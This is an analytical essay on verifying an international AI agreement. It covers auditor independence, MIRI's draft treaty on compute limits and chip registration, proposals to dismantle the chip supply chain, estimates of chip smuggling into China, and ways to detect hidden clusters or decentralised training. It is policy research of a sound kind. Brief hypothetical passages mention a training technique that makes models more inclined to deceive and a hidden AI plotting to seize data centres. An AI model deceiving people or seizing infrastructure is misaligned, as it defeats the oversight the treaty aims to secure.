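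Inspectors may also have reasons to overlook what they find. The AI Futures Project imagines American companies training a shared political bias into their models. Government auditors might be too busy to notice, or might ignore it because their own government has the same bias. Chinese auditors on the site might not care. In company audits, the auditor often depends on the company for fees. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and an official body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

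Independent and diligent auditors could still be wrong. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, of which only the highest would let auditors rule out that a company had deceived them about something important. They judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible and that the best existing practice had reached only the lowest. An agreement between rivals needs a higher level than that, because a government that wants to cheat will try to deceive its inspectors. Publication would give more people a chance to spot a forged log, though the forgery could still mislead the public.

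Defenders of restricted disclosure can reply that governments could admit more inspectors. Staff from rival companies understand the technology and would be motivated to catch reckless competitors. Academics with security clearance could bring other expertise, and neither group would need to publish the methods.

A simple model shows what wider access gains and costs. Suppose each reader has a probability *p* of noticing a particular dangerous flaw, and a probability *q* of leaking the method behind it within a year. If *n* people read the research independently, the chances that at least one notices and that at least one leaks are

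$$P_{\text{notice}} = 1 - (1 - p)^n \qquad P_{\text{leak}} = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

The table uses invented values of 5% for *p* and 0.5% for *q*.

| People with access | Chance that someone notices the flaw | Chance that someone leaks the method |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 10% |
| 60 | 95% | 26% |
| 200 | more than 99.9% | 63% |

Going from 20 readers to 60 raises the chance of noticing the flaw by 31 percentage points and the chance of a leak by about 16. Going from 60 to 200 raises the chance of noticing the flaw by only 5 points and the chance of a leak by 37. Real readers are not independent, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. Another 40 officials from one ministry would therefore help less than the table shows, and a mixture of officials, academics and competitors would probably do better.

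The drawback of admitting more readers also depends on who already has access. Suppose a campus under filtered transparency employs 2,000 researchers who regularly go home, each with the same 0.5% chance of leaking the method. The chance of at least one leak is already above 99.9%, so another 200 cleared outsiders would add almost nothing to it. A government that lets its researchers go home therefore has little security reason to keep the number of reviewers small. Under algorithmic security it does have such a reason, because every extra reviewer must move in and stay.

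Companies would still object to letting competitors' staff read their code, since those staff could take the methods back to their employers. Governments would also decide which academics to clear, and a government that wanted a favourable answer could choose people likely to give it. Rival companies might readily report each other's violations, but they would have much less reason to report that the industry's rules were too weak.

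## The case for halting or shrinking AI development instead

Publication and restricted inspection are both ways to supervise research that continues. If governments stop companies from building more capable models, inspectors have far fewer new methods to review, and fewer of those methods can reach a hidden project.

Supporters of this approach disagree about what to restrict. Some would limit the compute developers may use for training, some would destroy the factories that make the chips, and some would stop researchers from publishing.

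### MIRI's agreement: limit training and count the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty with commentary by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. They argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence or can predict how much training would make a model dangerous. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared the present course to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The proposed halt could last for decades, and governments might lift it once alignment researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in their field.

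The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. The time a training run takes is

$$T = \frac{C}{n \times r \times u}$$

where *C* is the number of operations, *n* the number of chips, *r* the top speed of each chip and *u* the share of that speed the run actually achieves. The MIRI team assumes that an H100 works at low numerical precision, which makes it faster, and achieves half its top speed. The table applies the same assumptions to each limit.

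| Size of the training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| More than 10²³ FLOP, if it modifies a model older than the agreement | Prohibited | More than 73 days |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 2 years |

The upper limit is below the training compute some developers had already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, and the body that runs the agreement could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

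The table also shows why the draft requires owners to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the upper limit, while 100,000 would need less than three hours. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would cross the threshold by accident. Scher put the threshold at eight chips in August 2025, and the later draft leaves open a return to that number. The case for eight is strongest for old models, because an owner with 16 unregistered chips could break the rule on modifying those models in about ten weeks.

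Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities. It would then give the agreement's technical body a register of the chips, with locations and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had overseen its destruction, so a country could not explain missing chips by claiming they had been thrown away.

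Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked the output. Scher estimates that only about three factories worldwide make the main processors for these chips. The United States and China, which would lead the agreement, could also limit annual production so that no country could build up a large stock and then withdraw.

### Why a halt needs little disclosure of methods

Inspectors enforcing a halt mostly have to establish that nobody is running a large training job, whereas under Plan A they have to understand a new training method well enough to decide whether it is safe. They can learn much of what they need to enforce a halt from the number of chips, the electricity the chips use and the data that passes between them. Training generally requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections between groups of chips could make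 large training runs impractical without anyone reading a company's code.

There are exceptions. Before a training run in the monitored range, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and training data. The run would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could not take any data away. But the developer could use only techniques from an approved list, so the inspectors should rarely learn a method that their governments did not already know. This would mostly remove the largest source of leaks under the other proposals, which is a steady supply of new frontier methods.

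This advantage depends on how capable AI is when the halt begins. Once existing models can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors also have to check what people ask those models to do, which is more intrusive and much harder. The MIRI team wrote that existing models, as of August 2025, did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. Models have improved considerably since then, so a halt that began now might need more disclosure than the draft provides for.

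### The ban on research

Limiting compute would not be enough on its own. The MIRI team cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued for three years, 16 chips could do in 27 days what now takes them two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, according to the same research.

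The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on training a model across many small sites and on designing better AI chips. Some of this work would be illegal, and the rest could continue under supervision. Countries could not get around the ban by funding, teaching or publishing the banned research elsewhere. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

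To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The MIRI team estimates that the top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers and that a few hundred people are probably critical to frontier development. An intelligence service could watch them, but a handful of people exploring an entirely different kind of AI on ordinary computers could easily escape attention. Scher called verifying the ban one of the plan's weak points.

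He also worried that both governments might set some chips aside before inspectors arrived and assign top scientists to secret projects. The draft's main remedy for a suspected secret site is a challenge inspection, which requires the host country to open the site within 24 hours. But such an inspection needs the consensus of a council whose first members are the United States and China, so the draft apparently lets either government veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft expects the two countries' intelligence services to do much of the work of finding secret sites.

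A halt would leave a hidden project with fewer new ideas to copy, but it would not make the project easier to find. It would also have major drawbacks. The MIRI team acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead in AI and that everyone would forgo useful new systems. It also concedes that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, though it considers a race to superintelligence a much greater threat to freedom.

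### Plan S and the destruction of the chip supply chain

The AI Futures Project has its own version of a long shutdown, called Plan S. A member of the group wrote in the discussion under its launch post that Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A. The group's main objection to Plan S is that the race would resume once the agreement broke down.

One contributor to the discussion suggested that the United States, its allies and China scrap a large part of the world's AI chips, along with the chip factories and the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so that they could not race to develop AI. They would also destroy the equipment needed to build those machines and split up the teams that know how to use it. The contributor expected that if the agreement failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train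 cutting-edge AI again, and could use that time to revive the deal.

The proposal rests on the view that governments are bad at controlling research. The contributor imagined a scenario in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a dataset that makes its model more pleasant to use. Academics tell the American regulator that the model also seems smarter. The regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined out of concern about an ocean data centre that is harming fish. By the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the technique. Months later, tests suggest that the technique may be making models more inclined to deceive people. The president, who is already occupied with a war and a conference about the fish, then has to persuade other leaders to stop their companies from using it.

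The contributor thought that regulation of this kind could slow progress by no more than a factor of two, and that governments would be better at regulating chips, factories and machines because these are physical objects. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A, which also controls physical objects. But Plan A depends on officials recognising a dangerous method quickly, and the story gives plausible reasons they might not.

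*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, a 2026 blog post, makes a similar proposal. It suggests that governments compensate the companies they close and buy back unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. It argues that consumers would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much recently. Governments might have to monitor people who used to work in the industry, but the post presents this as a way to avoid worse surveillance later, since governments may end up monitoring everyone who owns a computer if dangerous AI keeps getting cheaper.

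The MIRI team also considered this option. It agrees that without chips or factories a country might need a decade or more to break out of the agreement, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. It chose to keep the chips because it thinks inspectors can monitor them, and because people benefit from running today's models.

Plan A would increase the world's compute rather than shrink it, which makes a breakdown more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* says that a delay of even days in destroying a defector's data centres could be fatal. A world with few data centres would have less to destroy in a crisis.

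### What a hidden cluster is worth when nobody else has one

The main difficulty with the dismantling proposal is that the more chips it removes, the more a hidden cluster matters. In the Plan A scenario, 100,000 hidden chips would be about 0.05% of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents, and their owner would be far behind the open projects. If everyone else had destroyed their chips, the same cluster might be the most powerful in the world.

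A member of the AI Futures Project described a scenario in which this could go wrong. By 2040, the economy has recovered from the loss of the chip industry, but talks on restarting AI safely have stalled. A hidden project has made its methods ten to a hundred times as efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. The member did not think it obvious which plan would turn out better.

The contributor who proposed dismantling replied that most AI chips probably fail after about five years of use, and a hidden project could not buy new ones. These failures would weaken the project, but possibly not enough. Suppose it starts with 100,000 chips and a fifth of those still working fail each year. After ten years, about 10,700 still work. If the project's methods have become ten times as efficient by then, it can do roughly what it could at the start, and if they have become a hundred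 times as efficient, it has the equivalent of more than a million of the original chips. The failure rate is invented, and a project that ran its chips gently or stored some of them would lose fewer.

The contributor had other reasons to worry less about hidden projects. Governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip factories might not want to start such a project, and spies would probably find it if they did (the contributor put the chance above 70%). A hidden AI would also have to start by building factories that other countries could see, because there would be no data centres or robots to seize. Under Plan A, these would already exist, and a hidden AI that outsmarted all the others could plot to seize them.

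Another participant doubted that fear would keep governments honest, because each country might still gain an advantage from AI slightly more powerful than the agreement allowed, however low the limit. The contributor answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would benefit from cheating. That is true, but the parties to this agreement would be relying on each other to do so for decades.

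They also disputed the economic cost. The contributor first guessed that dismantling would cause a stock market crash no more than twice as large as Plan A's. Another participant objected that investors would lose much more from a century without AI-driven growth than from a ten-year delay. The contributor accepted this but noted that Plan A also starts with a complete stop, and investors could not be sure it would end. The contributor then revised the guess, estimating that Plan A's initial crash would be 30–50% as large as the one from dismantling.

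Whether a long halt is worth its downsides depends on how people use the time. The contributor hoped that in a century the great powers might get on as well as France and Germany do now. A supporter of Plan S wanted to use the time to increase human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to build. The AI Futures Project replied that raising everybody's intelligence substantially would take at least 40 years, and that smarter people might build superintelligence sooner. Plan A predicts that people would learn more from years of work with systems at about human level, which a complete halt would rule out.

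### Restricting publication

The commenter under the launch post who wanted legal limits on teaching and publishing feared that someone would find a method efficient enough to make small clusters dangerous. On that view, publication is a large part of the danger. The commenter quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects the decisive ideas to come from people who experiment with small models and post their results online. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups and individuals could then probably train a superintelligence from scratch.

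The commenter wanted to reserve advanced knowledge for researchers with security clearance, who would sign a statement acknowledging that disclosure is a serious crime. American and Chinese officials would work in each other's laboratories. This resembles filtered transparency, but the commenter wanted to slow research drastically, and argued that most progress in AI has come from researchers giving their discoveries away, as Google did with the transformer. Ideally, the commenter wanted governments to close the AI companies but let people keep using models already in wide use.

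Publishing a new technique can be dangerous even if training a new model still takes a great deal of compute. Another participant pointed out that the technique might make existing models dangerous if their weights are already public. Nobody can recall those weights, so keeping the technique secret would be one of the few protections left.

American law offers some precedent for such secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it was created, even if a private researcher produced it. But Scher considers it unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Later efforts to control the publication of encryption methods also ended without a decisive judgment. A government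 could start more gently by withdrawing funding, as the United States did in 2014 for experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

Some people doubt that a sudden discovery is likely enough to justify these measures. A participant in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, another online discussion, thought that sudden improvements that need far less compute than frontier systems use have been rare. Even if they are rare, one is much more likely to occur over the decades an agreement has to last than in any particular year.

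A member of the AI Futures Project objected that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. The commenter replied that people who remain unconvinced have already failed to learn from plenty of evidence, so more research papers would not change their minds. This reply is weak if companies are still building new models, because outsiders then have to judge particular systems as well as whether AI is dangerous in general. It is stronger under a complete ban, which leaves far fewer new systems to judge.

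Another participant asked the commenter what would happen after the discovery. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would know the method, and both could probably hide more compute than anybody else. Each could then run a superintelligence without the other's knowledge. The commenter conceded that secrecy would do little at that point. Even if only the two governments had the method, the commenter put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%. The benefit of restricting publication was that it would delay the discovery. Both governments could safely know such a method only if neither could run it in secret, which again depends on how many chips each could hide.

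## How much of the world's AI compute can be counted

Governments cannot count hidden chips directly. They can add up the chips that factories have made, subtract the ones that no longer work, and subtract the ones that inspectors have found. The remainder is missing:

$$M = P - B - F$$

If *P* is the number of chips produced, *B* the number broken or scrapped, and *F* the number found, then *P* − *B* − *F* chips are missing. Some of these may belong to a hidden project, others may be in a storeroom, and some may never have existed because a clerk entered the same shipment twice.

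This method subtracts large numbers to get a small one, so a modest percentage error in any of the large numbers can be larger than the result. The table illustrates this with invented figures, in H100-equivalents.

| Quantity | Estimate | Error | Error in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 50,000,000 | 2% | 1,000,000 |
| Broken or scrapped | 2,000,000 | 25% | 500,000 |
| Found at declared sites | 47,250,000 | 0.5% | about 236,000 |
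| Missing | 750,000 | | about 1,100,000 |

The last error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other three, which assumes they are independent. The parties would estimate that 750,000 chips were missing, but the real number could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nearly 1.9 million. Halving the error in the production figure would cut the combined error to about 750,000 chips, while counting the declared sites perfectly would barely change it.

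### From the factory to the data centre

Outsiders usually have to estimate chip production from revenue. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a database of chip sales that the group estimates from financial reports, company disclosures and other sources. If a company earns $10 billion from a chip, an assumed average price of $25,000 gives sales of 400,000 chips, but if the actual average was $30,000, the company sold only about 333,000. Inspectors with access to the factory's records would avoid this problem, though they would still have to separate working chips from faulty ones.

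Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides the estimated totals of AI chips among their owners, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and Epoch's own study of large data centres. It concludes that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together had just over 5% at the end of 2025. This concentration would greatly help an agreement, because inspectors could find most of the world's chips by visiting a few companies.

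The estimates for individual owners can still be far off. Google's custom chips, called TPUs, make up almost 4 million of its H100-equivalents, with an estimated range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That range is 1.4 million wide, nearly three times the size of the hidden project in the Plan A scenario. Google presumably knows the true number and would have to declare it, but the other side would need a way to check the declaration.

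The company that uses an AI chip is often not the one that owns it. According to Epoch AI, virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to their cloud partners. A total based on company declarations would count the same chips twice if both the developer and its cloud company declared them, and would omit them if each left it to the other.

An existing US export rule caps shipments of certain chips to China at half the number already bought for use in the United States, so applying it requires knowing who bought the chips. CNAS (2026) used an estimate that Nvidia had sold two million H200 chips and assumed that American customers bought 85% of them, which would allow shipments of up to 850,000 to China. If the American share were 75%, the cap would be 750,000.

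Inspectors can test a declaration without looking at every chip. Suppose an owner declares 100,000 chips at a site but has secretly removed 1,000. Inspectors who pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one missing chip. They would have to check that nobody had copied the serial numbers, and sampling cannot reveal an undeclared site.

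Comparing sales with inspections can also reveal processors that are unaccounted for. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 processors. Investigators can start by asking about the other 50,000 or so, although the difference doesn't prove that anyone smuggled them.

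### Counting from outside

If inspectors cannot enter a site, they have to estimate its contents from outside. Satellite images can show the building, the electrical equipment and the cooling units. An analyst can use the cooling units to estimate how much heat the site produces, then how much power the chips draw and roughly how many there are. The largest sites are conspicuous. xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer as of March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

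Compute can also be estimated from power capacity. After OpenAI disclosed the total for its data centres, Epoch AI converted it to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. But the conversion depends heavily on the age of the chips. In the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 each year, so a site with chips three years newer could do about 2.4 times as much computing on the same power. Satellite images do not show which chips a site contains or how many of its halls are still empty.

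Outside observation can also miss whole sites. The same work, which drew on public records, captured only an estimated 10–20% of AI supercomputers. Governments could do better with electricity records, higher-quality images and spies. Even so, outsiders can estimate how many chips exist much more easily than they can locate them all.

Anyone hiding a project would try to make it look as little like Colossus as possible. If each chip used as much power as it does in an ordinary H100 machine, 500,000 H100s would draw about 640 megawatts before cooling, but newer chips would need much less for the same amount of computing. Kokotajlo said his group's example of a hidden project sits under a hydroelectric power station. Satellite images would show little there once construction was over.

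### Old chips and new chips

Once an agreement is in force, inspectors at a factory can record each new chip as it leaves and require the buyer and the data centre to confirm that it has arrived. If a shipment does not arrive, the inspectors find out quickly and know who had it last.

Chips sold before the agreement have no such tracking records. Sellers kept records for billing and repairs, and had little reason to track a chip after its first sale. Chips scrapped without a record look the same as stolen ones, and anyone who wanted to hide chips could do so before inspections began.

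*Introducing Plan A* calls finding the existing chips "only slightly harder" than controlling new ones, because most are in giant data centres and customer records should lead to the rest. This is probably right for most chips but less convincing for the last few percent, which include the chips someone has deliberately hidden.

The old chips will make up a shrinking share of the total. Epoch AI's ownership figures imply a world stock of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the Plan A scenario has about 200 million in 2029. If 3% of the 2025 stock is untracked and factories register all but 0.1% of the chips made afterwards, there would be 600,000 untracked old chips and 180,000 untracked new ones by 2029. The tracked share would rise from 97% to 99.6% even if inspectors found none of the untracked old chips.

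Many of the old chips would have broken by then, or would be slow compared with new ones. The calculation still gives governments a reason to start keeping better records before they have an agreement, because most of the chips they would need to find in 2029 did not yet exist in 2025. CNAS has recommended location verification (technical ways of confirming where a chip is) to keep scarce chips from unauthorised users. Chipmakers could presumably build this into new chips more easily than owners could add it to old ones.

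### How many chips smugglers took to China

Chip smuggling into China offers the best evidence of how many chips can escape the records. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute.

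Epoch AI made two separate estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips reaching users there. It ran simulations that drew thousands of possible values for each uncertain number, which gave a range of totals.

On the supply side, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. About 90% of that amount comes from two cases, one involving Megaspeed and the other involving employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting chips worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI then reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and increased it to allow for undetected smuggling.

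The second adjustment has a huge effect. Suppose that 150,000 of the reported chips really did reach China:

| Share of smuggling that investigators detected | Total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 80% | about 188,000 |

Epoch AI's median estimate of the detected share is 25%, with a 90% range of 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a footnote. The researchers drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). They argue that chip smuggling is more like fraud than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier deals. This is reasonable, but it means that the most influential number in the estimate comes largely from other kinds of crime. The supply-end estimate is about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

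To estimate smuggling from the Chinese end, Epoch AI adapted a method from CNAS, multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed China had between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that around 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, and scaled up the result to include the rest. This gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

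Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to the indictments and other supply-side evidence. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified if the two estimates go wrong for different reasons. But some cases appear in both, so the uncertainty may be wider than the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' figures implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at the publication ChinaTalk later estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement is weaker confirmation than independent estimates would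 provide, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

According to Epoch AI, smugglers moved about 159,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. CNAS (2023), published when there was little evidence of large-scale smuggling, calculated that in the best case for smugglers, about 4% of the AI chips made in 2025 could reach China this way.

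Epoch AI's ownership estimates leave smuggled chips out of China's share. The world total should still include them, because they were made and sold, so the estimates probably count them under owners elsewhere. Moving 660,000 H100-equivalents to China would raise its share from just over 5% to about 8% without changing the world total. Even a perfect count of production would therefore not have revealed the mistake.

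### Export controls compared with a treaty

Inspectors under a treaty would not necessarily also miss 3% of the world's chips, because export controls are American rules that China has little reason to help enforce. Selling the restricted chips is legal in China, so dealers can advertise them. Under a treaty, China would have promised to register its chips, and foreign inspectors could visit the sites where they were kept.

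Companies that inspect chips today may do so for reasons other than detecting smuggling. In one case that Epoch AI includes among its smuggling reports, a Chinese appliance company placed a $120 million order, which was large enough to require Nvidia's staff to visit and check that the equipment was properly installed.

Plan A would legally require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register and accept inspections, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Customers would also need permission to resell chips. Alexander compares this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which bind manufacturers and pharmacies without turning the country into a surveillance state. The comparison is a fair answer to people who think that tracking chips requires a dictatorship. But it also suggests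 that a count could still miss some chips, since plenty of regulated pills reach people who have no prescription.

A government cheating on a treaty could also have some advantages that ordinary smugglers lack. Journalists and researchers can find dealers because dealers have to look for customers. A government supplying its own hidden project wouldn't need to advertise, and its intelligence service could help. Epoch AI acknowledges that journalists have more trouble learning about chips that a buyer imports for itself. Half of the smuggling study relies on evidence from dealers, which might not exist for a state project.

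A government could also hide some of its own chip production instead of smuggling chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei now supplies more of China's AI compute than Nvidia does, based on official performance figures. American export records cannot show how many chips a Chinese factory has made. China would have the same worry about the United States, on a larger scale. If the five big American companies own 70% of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, hiding 1% of their stock would conceal 140,000 H100-equivalents.

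The smuggled chips are also scattered among many owners. One dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A government that wanted to use all 660,000 for one project would have to collect them from these owners, some of whom would be using them to run businesses. So although the smuggling estimate gives a rough idea of how many chips can go missing from American records, it is a poor guide to how many one project could gather.

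### The claims that 99% and 98.5% are within reach

Supporters of Plan A use two percentages that are easy to confuse. One comes from Kokotajlo's 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, in which he said that something like 99% of the compute useful for AI progress would be in large data centres owned by big companies. Asked how much would be elsewhere, he called the number "a bit uncertain" and said it was effectively about 1%.

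The 99% figure describes where useful chips are. It suggests that an agreement can mostly ignore laptops and the servers of small companies, but it doesn't mean that inspectors would know about all the large data centres. If a government secretly put 500,000 chips under a mountain, they would still be part of the 99%.

The 98.5% figure for tracking appears in *Introducing Plan A*, also by Alexander, who attributes it to the AI Futures Project's work on hidden projects. He wrote some of Plan A, but says that the essay contains his own opinions and that the group has not officially endorsed it. The figure is an estimate of what governments could achieve, since nobody has yet carried out such a search.

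Alexander also describes the 98.5% figure in two ways. He first says that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, but later says that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at monitored sites. With a world stock of 200 million H100-equivalents, missing 1.5% of all chips would leave 3 million uncounted. If China owned 5% of that stock, missing 1.5% of its chips would leave only 150,000 uncounted. The hidden project in the scenario has 500,000, which matches neither figure, though it would be 1.5% of China's total if China owned about 33 million.

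Finding 98.5% of China's compute would be hard because so much of it may be smuggled. If the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, the total was about 2 million, and inspectors could have missed no more than 30,000. Even with a perfect record of every legal chip, they would have had to find about 95% of the smuggled ones.

Honest Chinese officials might be able to do that by ordering owners to come forward. But Alexander wants the agreement to work even if each side tries as hard as it can to cheat. In that case, the officials might keep some of the smuggled chips for themselves. The task could be easier by 2029 if most of China's chips were new and registered. Until somebody has tried it, 98.5% is best treated as a planning assumption.

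### Phones, computers and small clusters

Someone evading monitoring could try to avoid large data centres by linking many small machines over the internet, a method developers call decentralised training. Each machine works on part of the training data and regularly exchanges model updates with the others. These exchanges are the main difficulty because ordinary internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre.

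Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. Even that run used specialised AI chips in different places. Phones and home computers would be much worse, because they have little memory and take too long to exchange data. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. That is hundreds of millions of devices, and Alexander thinks that even the Chinese government could not enlist so many in secret.

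The 0.1% figure is a record, not a physical limit, and somebody may break it. The number of devices could also grow. Alexander says that, at current rates, consumer hardware production would double by the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI made the economy grow much faster. Plan A suggests that governments then limit production with tradable permits, have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, or both.

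Small clusters of real AI chips are a more serious problem. MIRI's draft treaty requires owners to register clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents. It also forbids linking smaller clusters to train a model, but inspectors who found one small cluster might be unable to prove that it belonged to a network. The owner could claim to be using the cluster for something harmless.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this loophole. A researcher reviewed published experiments on decentralised training and built a simulator to predict how well it would work at larger scale. MIRI then changed its proposed definition so that owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Under the old definition, someone trying to evade the rules could have chosen chips with more memory for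 the same speed. A cluster of chips with twice the memory of an H100 would now reach the limit with eight chips instead of 16.

In the simulation, the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and require five times as many clusters. Doubling the cost might not stop a rich government. The number of clusters is probably the greater obstacle, because the network would need tens of thousands and technicians would have to visit each one.

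Suppose every cluster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the network each year. The chance that at least one does is then about 33% with 4,000 clusters and about 86% with 20,000. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and the clusters would not be independent, since one well-run security service could protect them all. Investigators would also have to trace the other clusters from the one they found, which MIRI admits a cheater could make difficult.

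The simulation is limited because it extrapolates from small experiments to networks that nobody has built. Better methods for training over slow connections could reduce both the cost and the number of clusters.

The registration threshold also leaves some chips uncounted by design. If 50,000 universities and companies each had eight H100s, they would legally own 400,000 unregistered chips. Inspectors would have to allow for these chips when they compared production with declarations, and a cheat could claim that missing chips were among them. A lower threshold would leave fewer chips unregistered, but inspectors would have many more owners to visit.

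MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret, partly because governments would already have found a very large percentage of the world's chips. Its argument therefore depends on an accurate first count. If that count missed several hundred thousand chips, a cheat could have enough to build the network, and the other side would have to rely on a technician, a spy or a lucky inspection to find it.

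## How to check what the counted chips are doing

Counting the world's chips does not show what they compute. The owner of a declared data centre might disguise forbidden training as customer service, or report the training honestly and hope inspectors don't notice that it breaks a rule.

Misuse of either kind adds to the error left over from counting. Let *S* be the world's stock of compute and *t* the tracked share, as before, and let *m* be the share of tracked compute that owners misuse without inspectors noticing. The compute available for forbidden work is then at most

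$$H = (1 - t) \times S + m \times t \times S$$

In the Plan A scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents and a hidden project has 500,000, so the tracked share is 99.75%. If owners misuse 1% of the tracked compute, that adds nearly 2 million H100-equivalents, and the effective monitoring error rises from 0.25% to about 1.25%. Counting chips more accurately would then barely reduce the error. The formula gives an upper limit, because the misused chips may belong to many owners who are not working together. Inspectors also know where the tracked chips are, so they can visit the site if they become suspicious.

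*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the problem into four claims that inspectors have to confirm: owners have described their computing work accurately, that work obeys the rules, the declared data centres do no other large-scale work, and there are no undeclared data centres. A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the easiest. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation of each of the first three claims but only a 30% chance of finding an undeclared data centre, the overall chance of catching a rational cheat is about 30%.

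The analysis covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Smaller violations could fall within most methods' margin of error.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle confirm all four claims without the others.

| Layer | What it observes | What inspectors must assume | Readiness in July 2025 |
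|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data on the chip | The owner and the chip's suppliers cannot secretly defeat the features | Limited versions on sale; secure ones may require new chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | No traffic bypasses the taps, and inspectors can have it decrypted | Analysis methods incomplete; the strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
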